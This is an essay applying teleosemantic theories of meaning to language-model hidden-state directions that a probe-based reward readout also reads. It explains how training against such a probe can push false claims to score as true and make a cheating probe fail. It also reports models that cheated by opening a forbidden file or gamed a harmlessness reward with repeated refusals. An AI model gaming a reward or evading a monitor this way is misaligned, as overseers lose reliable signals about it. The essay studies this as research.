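# Which consumer fixes the meaning of a hidden direction that a reward function reads

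## Producers, consumers and a reward that reads a hidden state

Consumer-based theories of meaning, from the philosophy of mind, hold that an internal state, such as a pattern of brain activity, means what the systems that use it need it to mean. Philosophers developed these theories for animal signals and for states inside animals' heads, where the users of a state mostly need the same thing from it. Some recent methods of training neural networks give one internal state two users. The network's later stages of processing use the state to determine the output, and a program outside the network turns the same state into a reward that shapes further training. If the two users need different things, it is unclear what the state means and therefore when it is wrong. Philosophers have written almost nothing about this case, so judging it requires extending a general theory developed for something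 else.

### Hidden states, directions and rewards

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, processes text in small pieces, passing each through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for that piece, called the *hidden state*, which the next layer takes as input. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text.

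A *direction* is a vector **v** of fixed weights, one for each number in a hidden state **h**. Its *activation* is the dot product **v** · **h**, the sum of the entries of **h** after each is multiplied by its weight. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts as directions. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which uses one direction to detect and steer a model's unsupported statements, calls this idea the linear representation hypothesis and describes it as the claim that a sum of relatively few such directions approximates what the network holds at a given point.

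To find a direction, researchers usually fit a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from hidden states. For truth, they collect claims, label them true or false, record the hidden state that each claim produces, and adjust **v** and an offset *b* until σ(**v** · **h** + *b*) comes out near 1 for true claims and near 0 for false ones. (σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.)

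In reinforcement learning, a network produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward normally depends on the output alone, for instance on whether a piece of code runs. A *reward readout* is a probe whose output serves as all or part of the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such probes in *Features as Rewards* to reward a model for retracting or correcting its false claims, though the probes read a frozen copy of the original model rather than the one being trained.

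### What a vervet's alarm call means

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played recordings of the calls to wild vervets when no predator was present. Leopard alarms sent monkeys running into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. The monkeys did not respond this way every time. When they were on the ground, at least one ran into a tree in 8 of 19 leopard playbacks, compared with 2 of 14 eagle playbacks and 2 of 19 snake playbacks.

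*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) uses these calls to introduce the theory of that name, which explains meaning through biological function. The terms *producer* and *consumer* come from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. The producer makes the representation, and the consumer responds to it. Here the producer is the monkey that calls, and the consumer is the monkey that hears the call and climbs. On this theory, a representation stands for the condition that ensures that the consumer's response achieves its end. The response to the leopard call is climbing a tree, and its end is staying alive. Climbing serves that end only when a leopard is there; otherwise it wastes effort. So the call means "leopard", whatever else may trigger it. Papineau gives the same account of states within one head, with the visual system as producer and the motor system as consumer.

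The account relies on the notion of a *selected-effect function*, which is the effect that explains why selection or training kept a thing. Kidneys have many effects, but filtering waste from the blood is the one that explains why natural selection kept them. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends this backward-looking definition (her own term is "proper function") because it covers things that cannot perform their function. A can opener too defective to open a can is still for opening cans. She accepts the strange consequence that a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by accident, would have a heart-like organ with no function. Applied to a neural network, the definition implies that a direction's function depends on its training history, so the finished weights alone cannot determine it.

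A *Normal condition*, with a capital N, is a circumstance that explains how a device performed its function in the past cases that got it selected. Such conditions can be rare. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga gives the example of sperm, whose Normal conditions include the presence of an ovum even though hardly any sperm meets one. Artiga defines a representation's *content* as the state of affairs that the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success has to mention. The least detailed explanation leaves out gravity and other background facts that a complete one would include. For example, the explanation of why climbing helped past vervets has to mention leopards.

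A state's content determines when the state is correct, and a state *misrepresents* when it occurs without that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why simple causal theories have trouble with misrepresentation. If a state means whatever causes it, and a small fox sometimes causes the state that cats usually cause, then the state means "cat or small fox" and the fox case is no error. Vervets in some places give the leopard call to spotted hyenas, so on a causal theory the call would mean "leopard or hyena". On a functional theory, giving the call to a hyena can be a mistake, depending on the history of the response. If climbing also saved vervets from hyenas often enough to help explain why the response survived, the content is broader, something like "dangerous ground predator", so the call is correct.

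Frequent error is no obstacle either. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of eagle calls. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit by looking up needlessly and 100 by being caught by an eagle. Looking up is then better on average if more than one call in a hundred is genuine. The response can persist even when 98 calls in every hundred are false alarms, and the two genuine calls still explain why it does.

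Real vervet calls are less clear-cut than the textbook case. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) confirmed that the three kinds of call differ acoustically, but vervets also make similar sounds in aggressive encounters. For *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* (2023), Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler played male alarm barks to eight females, once during a clash with a neighbouring group and once in a quiet period. During the clash, the females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time and were less vigilant. Listeners evidently combine the call with what they already know, so "the call means leopard" is shorthand for what it means in the right setting. Later layers likewise read a direction along with everything else in the hidden state.

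Leopards are a second audience for the vervets' leopard call. Isbell and Bidner (2016), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards*, put GPS collars on vervets and leopards in Kenya. On all three nights when a collared leopard was within 200 metres as the calling began, it moved at least 200 metres away within half an hour. On four nights without calls, leopards kept moving forward. The sample is small, at seven nights and two leopards, but camera-trap records from the same site suggest the same pattern. Isbell and Bidner suggest that leopards leave partly because the calls alert other prey and spoil the hunt. In Papineau's schema, the call then means something like "the prey here are alert" to a leopard and "leopard" to a vervet. The two conditions nearly always hold together, so choosing between them makes little difference.

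### A direction with two users

In the running example, the two users can differ in how they use the direction. A language model has a direction that is active when the model's current claim is true. Later layers read this direction, so the model states the claim flatly when the activation is high and adds "possibly" or "I am not sure" when it is low. In a further stage of training, developers attach a readout that rewards the model for the direction's activation.

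In a made-up example, the activation is +2 when the model claims that Canberra is the capital of Australia and −2 when it claims that Sydney is. The later layers make the model assert any claim that scores above 0. The reward equals the activation.

| | Vervet call | Direction, as later layers use it | Direction, as the readout uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Calling monkey | Earlier layers | Earlier layers |
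| Representation | Leopard call | Activation | The same activation |
| Consumer | Listening monkey | Later layers (the *internal consumers*) | Reward readout |
| What the consumer does | Climbs a tree | Asserts or hedges | Issues a reward, which changes the weights |
| Condition for success | A leopard is near | The claim is true | Disputed |

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also splits a model at a chosen hidden state into an upstream system that writes the state and a downstream system that reads it. Harding treats a probe as a researcher's instrument outside the system under study. Once the probe's output is used as reward, the probe is in effect a second downstream system.

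The last cell of the table is the difficult case. The developers presumably attached the readout to get more true claims, and if their purpose counts, the readout needs the same thing from the activation as the later layers do. But the reward depends only on the activation, so training can raise it either by making the model claim true things more often or by raising the activation on false claims. Suppose training raises the activation for "Sydney is the capital" from −2 to +2. The claim now earns a reward of 2, and the later layers cause the model to assert it. The hidden state misrepresents if the direction still means "this claim is true", but it is accurate if the direction has come to mean something like "this output earns reward".

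Millikan's theory allows a state to have several consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes representations, on her account, as messages from a producer to "one or more consumers". The stock example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. They all benefit from diving under the same condition, danger, so the theory needs no rule for choosing among them. When the candidate consumers are the later layers and the readout, it needs either such a rule or a reason to disqualify one of them. Millikan's *cooperation condition* might supply that reason. It requires that selection or learning shaped the producer and consumer so that each one's success depends on the other's.

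All this assumes that training can confer functions. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, count reinforcement learning among the processes that do. A rat keeps pressing a lever because food followed earlier presses, and they treat that persistence as a form of selection. Training a network is a less obvious case because it adjusts one set of weights step by step and does not breed from a population. The philosopher Justin Garson's broader notion of selection would help, since it requires only that some items persist where others do not, without any copying. Harding raises a harder problem, which is that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. In the running example, the later layers came to depend on the direction before any readout existed, so a theory that bases function on history must say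 which part of that history counts.

### Correlation, use and function

People who call something a "truth direction" may be describing what it correlates with, what it is used for, or what it is supposed to indicate. These three senses match Harding's three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) fairly well.

A probe measures correlation. If *Z* is the true-or-false label, the information that hidden states carry about it is I(*Z*; **h**) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | **h**), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state minus the uncertainty left afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss cannot, in expectation, fall below that remaining uncertainty, so H(*Z*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information. With equal numbers of true and false claims, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.3 bits means that the hidden states carry at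 least 0.7 bits about truth. They carry it in the sense that smoke carries information about fire, and the probe doesn't show whether the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the distinction between carrying information and using it as well established.

Correlation is also a poor guide to content. At Isbell and Bidner's site, leopard calls peaked around dusk and dawn, while leopards came closest around midnight. Across the hours of the night, calls and leopard sightings had a correlation of −0.70, which on its own would suggest that the call means "no leopard". The correlation is probably negative because the calls drive leopards away.

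Testing for use requires an intervention. Harding proposes altering the hidden state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while disturbing the rest as little as possible, and checking whether the output gets worse. *Steering*, a cruder related method, adds a vector to the hidden state to see whether behaviour changes. If the model in the running example stops hedging in the right places after such a change, its later layers were using the direction. But the experiment doesn't measure the readout's use of the direction, which shows up only over the course of training.

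Choosing between the two consumers means deciding what the direction is supposed to indicate, which is a question about its function. For Harding, a state is incorrect when it leads the downstream system, working as usual, to treat the input as having a property the input lacks. This is clear enough with one downstream system, but with two, someone has to decide which system's treatment counts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from its criteria, which makes it easier to say that a network represents something but leaves open whether the +2 for Sydney is an error.

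The candidate answers are these:

- The later layers fix the content, so the direction goes on meaning "this claim is true" and the high activation for Sydney is a mistake.
- The reward readout fixes it, because its payments explain why the direction now responds as it does.
- Each consumer fixes a content of its own, a reading that *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2022) invites by making consumers alone responsible for content, with no demand for cooperation.
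- The producer fixes it, so the direction means whatever the earlier layers have the function of detecting, as in the "input-based" theories of Karen Neander and others.
- Producer and consumer fix it jointly, through its *functional content*: the states of the world whose presence explains why both keep using the signal as they do.
- Nothing fixes it, and a direction whose users need incompatible things has no determinate content.

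## How the reward readout and the later layers each act on the direction

Several of these answers depend on why the direction came to respond as it does. In a trained network, this means asking which of the direction's effects led training to strengthen the weights that produce it. When a reward is computed from a hidden state, a change in those weights can raise the reward by two routes. Whether training uses both depends on how developers connect the readout.

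### Two terms in the gradient

Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and π(y) for the probability that the network produces output y in response to some prompt. A reward readout computes its reward R(y) from the hidden state **h** that goes with y. Both π(y) and **h** depend on θ. The expected reward is a sum over the possible outputs:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Write ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to every weight. The product rule gives

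∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), each sum is an average over the outputs that the network itself samples:

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

The *output term*, E[R ∇log π], makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *hidden-state term*, E[∇R], raises the scores of outputs that the network already produces. If the reward depends on the text alone, ∇R is zero and only the output term remains.

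Suppose the model in the running example names Canberra as the capital with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4. The activation is +2 for Canberra and −2 for Sydney, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Moving one percentage point of probability from Sydney to Canberra adds 0.04. Raising the activation for Sydney by 0.1 also adds 0.04, but doesn't make the model more accurate. The hidden-state term weights each output by how often the model produces it, so among false outputs, it pushes the activation up most for the ones the model produces most often.

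*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the output term to work from the 1960s and notes that the gradient of the reward is added to it whenever the reward also depends on the parameters. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) extends this formula to any computation that mixes random and deterministic steps. The derivative can't pass through a random step, because a small change in the weights changes the probability of each word but not the word that was sampled. A path from the weights to the reward through sampled text therefore contributes only to the output term. A readout on the network's own hidden state adds another path, from the weights to **h** to the score, with no random step in it.

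The hidden-state term also gives training more information than the output term, because it uses the score's derivative with respect to every entry of **h** rather than only the score's value. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates based on values alone tend to be noisier.

Programmers do mix up gradient terms. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found open-source projects that differentiate through a sampled estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved from a reference model, as if it were an ordinary loss, which generally gives the wrong gradient. So knowing that a method "uses a probe as a reward" isn't enough to tell which gradient terms its code follows.

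### Three ways to connect the readout

Developers can run the sampled text through a frozen copy of the network, or through a different network, and compute the score there. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy. Ordinary reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, work much the same way. A commenter on the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* observes that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on its own last hidden state. If the scoring network is frozen, the score of a given text cannot change with θ, so the output term is the complete gradient. But then, strictly speaking, only the later layers read the trained network's direction. The readout reads the frozen network's direction, and the trained network can affect the readout only through the text it writes.

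In the stopped-gradient setup, developers instead take the score from the network being trained but treat it as a constant. The score now depends on θ, but the code ignores that dependence, so training follows only the output term of the gradient. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out the same two terms and point out that stopping the gradient does not freeze the reader. The same sentence can therefore get a different score after the next update.

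If developers pass gradients through the readout, training follows the hidden-state term as well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. (What it calls a "frozen" probe is a fixed **v** applied to a changing network, not a frozen copy of the network.)

| | Frozen copy | Live activations, stopped gradient | Live activations, gradients passed through |
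|---|---|---|---|
| Whose hidden state the readout reads | The copy's | The trained network's | The trained network's |
| What training follows | The output term, which is the full gradient | The output term only | Both terms |
| How the earlier layers get credit | Through the later layers | Through the later layers | Through the later layers and directly through the readout |
| Score of a fixed text during training | Constant | Can drift | Training pushes it up |

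The third row of the table follows from the chain rule. Let θ_P be the weights of the earlier layers, the producer. They affect the output only by way of **h**, so

∂log π/∂θ_P = (∂**h**/∂θ_P)ᵀ ∂log π/∂**h**

Here **h** covers the hidden states at every position in the text, because later layers can use hidden states from earlier positions. The factor ∂log π/∂**h** measures how much a small change in each entry of **h** changes the output's log-probability, so it depends on the later layers but not on the readout's vector **v**. The score multiplies the whole expression, so it can enlarge, shrink or reverse the push on **h**, but the push is always along directions to which the later layers respond. In the frozen-copy and stopped-gradient setups, the gradient therefore reaches the producer only through the internal consumers. Passing gradients through the readout adds (∂**h**/∂θ_P)ᵀ **v**,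 a push along **v** that bypasses the later layers.

Fel and colleagues prove a simple instance of this for a two-layer linear model. An encoder W turns an input **x** into a hidden state, a fixed projection P deletes some directions from it, and an output layer **w** reads what is left. If δ is the error at the output, the encoder's weights change in proportion to −(P**w**) E[δ**x**]ᵀ. So for any data, training changes what the encoder writes only along P**w**, the direction that the output layer reads. What the encoder writes along the deleted directions stays as it was at initialization. In a network whose layers each add to a running total, this holds exactly only for the last block before the projection, because later blocks can read what earlier ones wrote before the projection deletes it.

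This suggests dividing a hidden state into a *read component*, which the internal consumers respond to, and an *unread component*, which does not affect them. The readout's vector can be divided the same way. In practice the division is a matter of degree. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a single later layer applies several thousand weight vectors to the hidden state, so few directions probably have exactly no effect. Fel and colleagues measure the degree partly with the dot product of **v** and the output's gradient at the hidden state. If the output is a linear function of the hidden state, this dot product is zero exactly when the output does not depend on **v**.

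If a theory bases content on history, its explanation of what the producer writes must include the later layers in all three setups. The explanation should also include the readout's scores, because they determine which outputs become more likely. But the readout's vector acts directly on the hidden state in only one setup.

### Same behaviour, different score

We can multiply everything that a trained network's earlier layers write to the hidden state by an invertible matrix A, and multiply the weights that later layers use to read it by A⁻¹, without changing the network's behaviour. A later layer that used to compute W**h** now computes (WA⁻¹)(A**h**), which equals W**h**. But a fixed reward readout now computes **v** · A**h** instead of **v** · **h**.

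The simplest example is to flip the sign of every activation along the direction, so the activation for Canberra becomes −2 and the activation for Sydney becomes +2. The signs in the later layers are flipped too, so the model still outputs that Canberra is the capital, but the unchanged readout now rewards Sydney.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) distinguishes functional symmetries, which are weight changes that preserve the function a network computes, from loss symmetries, which preserve the loss. It states that every functional symmetry is a loss symmetry. This holds when the loss depends only on the network's outputs, but fails for a reward that reads live hidden states, because A changes the reward while preserving the function.

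So behaviour alone does not determine the score that a fixed readout gives. Someone who knew everything about how the later layers use the hidden state could not predict the score without also knowing which coordinates the network happens to use.

A gradual change of basis leaves π(y) the same for every output, so the output term never pushes a network towards such a change. The hidden-state term can, because **v** · A**h** changes as the basis does.

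### Limits of the argument

Normalisation restricts the choice of A. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer reads it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root-mean-square size. *ARO* (2026), a paper about optimisers, restates an earlier theorem that an RMSNorm transformer behaves the same after any rotation of its hidden states. The same rotation has to apply to every matrix that "produces" or "consumes" the running total, because each layer adds its output to that total and both have to use the same coordinates. Stretching some directions more than others changes the root-mean-square size, so the transformer no longer behaves the same.

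LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out one direction and rules out arbitrary rotations, although engineers can rewrite such a network in RMSNorm form. This restriction seems to matter little in practice. When *ARO* swapped RMSNorm for LayerNorm in a small, randomly initialised transformer and rotated it, the predictions barely changed, whereas giving every matrix its own rotation changed them much more.

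A rotation preserves the length of **h** but can turn it to point in any direction, so rotation alone can move the score of a given state anywhere from −|**v**||**h**| to +|**v**||**h**|. Uniform scaling can also change the score. If a network doubles everything it writes to the hidden state, RMSNorm removes the factor of two before any later layer reads the state, but a readout attached before the normalisation measures double the activation.

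The equivalence can also fail when training resumes. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, rescales the update to each weight separately, so the course of training depends on the choice of coordinates. Two networks that differ only by a rotation start out behaving identically but may learn different things from the same further data.

Hidden states drift during training even without a push towards a new basis. For a linear readout, the score of a given text changes by at most |**v**| times the distance **h** has moved. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound of this form and notes that it is zero for a frozen encoder. The amount of drift in ordinary reinforcement learning depends on how it is measured. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted probes before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and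 found an average cosine of 0.44 between the old and new directions, where 1 would mean no rotation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through 13 GRPO checkpoints and found a small, gradual shift, mostly in about ten features and in the late layers. Both results can be true, because average activations can barely change while the direction that best separates two classes rotates.

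Much of this drift resembles a change of basis. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fitted a linear map with an offset between old and new hidden states, which restored the performance of old probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift, so the exact rotational symmetry of RMSNorm networks explains only part of it.

A rotated direction does not always spoil the readout either. Fel and colleagues trained a model against harmful answers with a reward from a frozen copy. The difference between the trained model's average hidden states for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50°, but the original probe still scored a harmful answer above a safe one 84% of the time, compared with 87% before training. The vector that joins two class averages is different from the vector that best separates the classes, and it can move a long way without invalidating that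 second vector.

Stopping the gradient also has a limit: it removes the direct push on the hidden state for a given text, but the output term still favours writing different text that scores higher for any reason. If claims in a confident tone happen to have high activations, the model learns a confident tone. After long training on the frozen-copy reward, the models of Fel and colleagues produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. If developers ran several trainings and kept the one with the highest score, they would also be selecting among weights directly, including weights that affect only the unread component.

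### When the two users conflict

We can use gradients to define conflict between the reward readout and the internal consumers. Let L measure how poorly the internal consumers perform at a given hidden state **h**. A small change in **h** reduces L fastest along **g** = −∂L/∂**h**, and a linear readout's score rises fastest along **v**. The readout and the internal consumers *conflict* at **h** when **g** · **v** is negative, because a small step along **v** then raises L. They agree when **g** · **v** is positive, and when it is zero, a small step along **v** leaves L unchanged to first order.

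Under this definition, the later layers and the readout can agree on one input and conflict on another. When the model claims that Canberra is the capital, a higher activation both improves the later layers' performance and raises the reward. When it claims Sydney, a higher activation still raises the reward, but the later layers perform better with a lower one. The unread component never contributes to conflict because **g** is zero there, so changes along it can raise the reward without making the later layers perform worse.

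However, this definition depends on coordinates. Rotating the hidden state, the reward readout and the later layers together preserves **g** · **v**, but rotating the network while **v** stays fixed does not. Flipping the sign of every hidden coordinate in the network, with **v** fixed, turns agreement into conflict on every input without changing the network's behaviour. Conflict therefore depends on the readout and the network's coordinates, and can't be determined from the network's behaviour alone.

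### A worked example

In a made-up example, a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a concept c is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false. The internal consumers read only h₁ and treat the claim as true when h₁ is above 0.5. The readout's score is 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. Before reward training, h₁ equals c and h₂ is 0, so false claims score 0 and true claims score 0.6. The developers set the readout's threshold halfway between these scores, at 0.3.

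Now they train with gradients passed through the readout. Training minimises

(h₁ − c)² + h₂² − (0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂)

The term (h₁ − c)² is the internal consumers' loss. The term h₂² represents weight decay and other pressures that keep activations small, and the bracket at the end is the reward. If the producer can adjust h₁ and h₂ freely for each value of c, setting the derivatives to zero gives 2(h₁ − c) = 0.6 and 2h₂ = 0.8, so h₁ = c + 0.3 and h₂ = 0.4.

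| | **h** before | Score before | **h** after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim (c = 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| True claim (c = 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.1 |

Both scores now exceed the readout's old threshold of 0.3, so it passes false claims along with true ones. The internal threshold of 0.5 still works because it lies between 0.3 and 1.3. The hidden state has lost no information, since the two scores are still 0.6 apart and a new readout threshold of 0.8 would separate them as well as the old one did.

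Of the 0.5 by which each score rose, 0.18 came from h₁ and 0.32 from h₂. At the start, **g** does not conflict with **v**, because h₁ already equals c and **g** is zero. They conflict once the reward has pushed h₁ past c. At the solution, **g** is (−0.6, 0) and its dot product with **v** is −0.36. They never conflict along h₂. Only the h₂² term limits h₂, and this limit benefits no consumer of the hidden state.

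The strength of the reward also affects whether the readout and the later layers agree. If the developers multiply the reward by λ, a false claim ends up with h₁ = 0.3λ and a score of 0.5λ. The readout classifies this hidden state as true once λ exceeds 0.6, but the later layers classify it as false until λ reaches about 1.67. Training also changes the later layers, so their threshold could rise with h₁, while a fixed readout's threshold cannot.

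With a stopped gradient, the result is different. Suppose the model asserts the claim with a probability p that depends only on h₁, and hedges otherwise. If asserting leads to a score of *s*₁ and hedging to a score of *s*₀, the expected push on h₁ is (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × dp/dh₁. The expected push on h₂ is (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × dp/dh₂, which is zero because p does not depend on h₂. If h₂ starts at 0, it stays there unless updates to the weights that produce h₁ also change h₂.

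If the readout takes its score before the model has chosen what to write, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are equal, so even h₁ gets no expected push. The output term depends only on differences between the scores of possible outputs, so adding 0.5 to every score, as the differentiated reward did, would produce no expected push through that term.

Fel and colleagues compared all three setups in an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target but was given only the target's range. It could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. The researchers subtracted a probe's score for cheating from the reward. With gradients passed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in 150 updates, where 0.5 is chance. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other setups, including one with a separate, larger model as the frozen reader.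 A newly fitted linear probe reached at least 0.97 in every case, so the information remained even where the original probe failed, as in the worked example. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* had guessed that reinforcement learning on a probe's score would defeat more probes than differentiating through it does, but there was no sign of that in these runs.

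Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers isolate the cause better. They started with a loss that a frozen copy computes from the model's output, then added a penalty that they differentiated through a fixed probe on the live activations. The chance that the original probe scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one fell from 82% to 67% in one model and from 84% to 74% in another. Each figure comes from a single run.

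That fall probably happens because the penalty applies only to words that score above a set margin. It lowers high scores and leaves low ones unchanged, which brings the scores of harmful and safe answers closer together. A uniform shift like the one in the worked example could not cause the fall, because it would keep the answers in the same order.

### Different timescales

The later layers use the direction on every input, while the network is computing its answer. If the activation is too high for a false claim, the model asserts that claim in the answer it is producing. The reward readout scores the text after it is written, and that score can change only the weights, through a small update averaged over many outputs. A high score for "Sydney is the capital" therefore makes the same answer slightly more likely next time or, if gradients pass through the readout, makes its activation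 slightly higher.

The effect of a score can also depend on the model's other attempts. In the arithmetic game, Fel and colleagues standardised each score within a group of 32 attempts, so the same activation could bring a penalty in one group and a bonus in another. The later layers do not compare attempts. In this respect, the readout is more like natural selection acting on vervets that give alarm calls than like a vervet that hears one.

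The readout usually stops acting when training ends, but its effect on the weights remains, and the later layers keep using the direction. Prasad and colleagues describe an exception in which their probes can also score several candidate answers from the finished model and select the best. The readout then affects individual answers immediately, but only by choosing among them, without changing the weights or hidden states.

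## The view that the network's own later layers fix the content

On one view, only the network's later layers count as consumers of the direction, so they alone fix its content. Training on the reward readout changes how the earlier layers set the activation, which can make it right more or less often but doesn't change what it means. If the later layers use the direction to represent truth, a high activation for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a mistake even if it is rewarded.

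The argument for this view extends Millikan's theory to trained networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more generally that teleosemantic theories are one way to explain how a state of a machine-learning system could have a determinate content, partly because they stress downstream consumers that use the content to guide further processing or action. Later layers do this for every input, whereas a readout's score does not guide either until the weights change.

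### The definition and its cooperation condition

Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, turns the mainstream version of the theory into a definition. A state R represents a state of affairs S if and only if there are a producer P and a consumer C such that:

- (1a) P has the function of producing R when S obtains.
- (1b) C has the function of bringing about some effect E, and the Normal explanation of how C does so involves S.
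- (2) P and C evolved together, so that a Normal condition for each one's proper performance is that the other is present and working properly.

The vervets' leopard call fits the first two conditions, with the caller as P, the listeners as C and a nearby leopard as S. Condition 2, the cooperation condition, requires each side to gain something from what the other does, though their interests don't need to be identical. That gain must be part of the reason that selection kept the mechanism. Callers would stop calling if they gained nothing from the listeners' response, and listeners would ignore the calls if they gained nothing from them.

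The cooperation condition matters most when a signal has an eavesdropper. Male wolf spiders court females by waving and tapping their forelegs, and jumping spiders, which hunt wolf spiders, use this display to find them. Suppose a male displays and only a jumping spider sees it. On Artiga's definition, the display still means "male willing to mate", because wolf spiders did not evolve it in cooperation with jumping spiders. Predation presumably affects how wolf spiders court, but affecting a signal's evolution is not enough to make an animal one of the consumers that fix the signal's content. Stegmann's rival theory would let the display mean "food" to the jumping spider.

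In the running example, the theory would treat the reward readout like the jumping spider. The readout responds to the activation and influences how it develops, but the activation did not get its meaning through cooperation with the readout. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how each condition applies to a network.

### Finding the consumer in a simple network

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that gives each word an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works much like a hidden state. According to Umeå University's identically titled announcement of a talk on the same project, the algorithm is Word2Vec, one of the first widely used methods of this kind. Word2Vec is a convenient test case because it has few parts and only one training stage.

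In a common version of Word2Vec, each word has an embedding **e** and a second vector **u**, which the algorithm uses when the word appears as another word's neighbour. For a word and a possible neighbour, it computes p = σ(**u** · **e**) from the word's **e** and the neighbour's **u**. Training pushes p towards 1 for pairs that occur near each other in real text and towards 0 for randomly drawn pairs. After a real pair, the algorithm adds a small multiple of (1 − p)**u** to **e** and the same multiple of (1 − p)**e** to **u**.

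Artiga's conditions fit this algorithm well. The embedding table is the producer. The neighbour vectors are the consumer, and their effect is a prediction about which words are nearby. The algorithm comes about as close to meeting the cooperation condition as a training rule can, because each vector's update is proportional to the other vector. If either were zero, the other would get no update from the pair.

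Suppose "leopard" and "spots" occur together 30 times in the text, and the algorithm also draws them 10 times as a random pair. If the vectors are long enough to give every pair its own best score *x*, training maximises 30 log σ(*x*) + 10 log σ(−*x*). The maximum is at σ(*x*) = 30/40, so *x* = log 3, or about 1.1. The consumer's prediction succeeds if this score matches the pattern of words in the text, whatever real leopards look like. This fits Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

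Mallory classifies embeddings as *pushmi-pullyu representations*, Millikan's term for states that both describe and direct. A vervet's snake call, for example, signals that a snake is present and directs other monkeys' response. Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. A direction in a hidden state is presumably a feature in this sense, so it could mean "this claim is true" even though the whole hidden state means something much more complicated.

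People who use Word2Vec often discard the neighbour vectors after training and feed the embeddings to another program, such as a classifier that sorts film reviews. According to a theory that bases meaning on history, the discarded vectors still fix what the embeddings mean. The classifier uses the embeddings but did not help shape them, much like a probe that researchers fit to a finished language model.

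### The conditions applied to both users

Developers usually fit a readout to recorded hidden states and then freeze it. Suppose they do so here, and the readout reads the trained network's own activations rather than a frozen copy's. If we take S to be "the claim is true", Artiga's conditions then give different results for the two users.

| Condition | Later layers | Frozen reward readout |
|---|---|---|
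| (1a) The producer has the function of writing a high activation when the claim is true | Met, if earlier training kept the producer's weights because they helped later layers assert true claims | Not met, because the reward strengthens whatever raises the score, on true and false claims alike |
| (1b) The consumer has a function whose Normal explanation mentions truth | Met, if asserting and hedging succeeded because of which claims were true | Arguably met, because fitting kept the vector **v** that best separated true claims from false ones |
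| (2) Producer and consumer developed together, each depending on the other's working properly | Met | Met in one direction at most |

Condition 2 has a fairly exact counterpart in the training gradients. Suppose a later layer computes W**h**, and let **δ** be the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to W**h**. The gradient for the later layer's weights is **δh**ᵀ, and the gradient that reaches the hidden state through this layer is Wᵀ**δ**. If the activation along some direction is always zero, the later layer's response to that direction never changes. The earlier layers receive no gradient through this layer for writing along a direction if W maps that direction to zero. So the earlier and later layers can each learn only through what the other contributes, as in Word2Vec.

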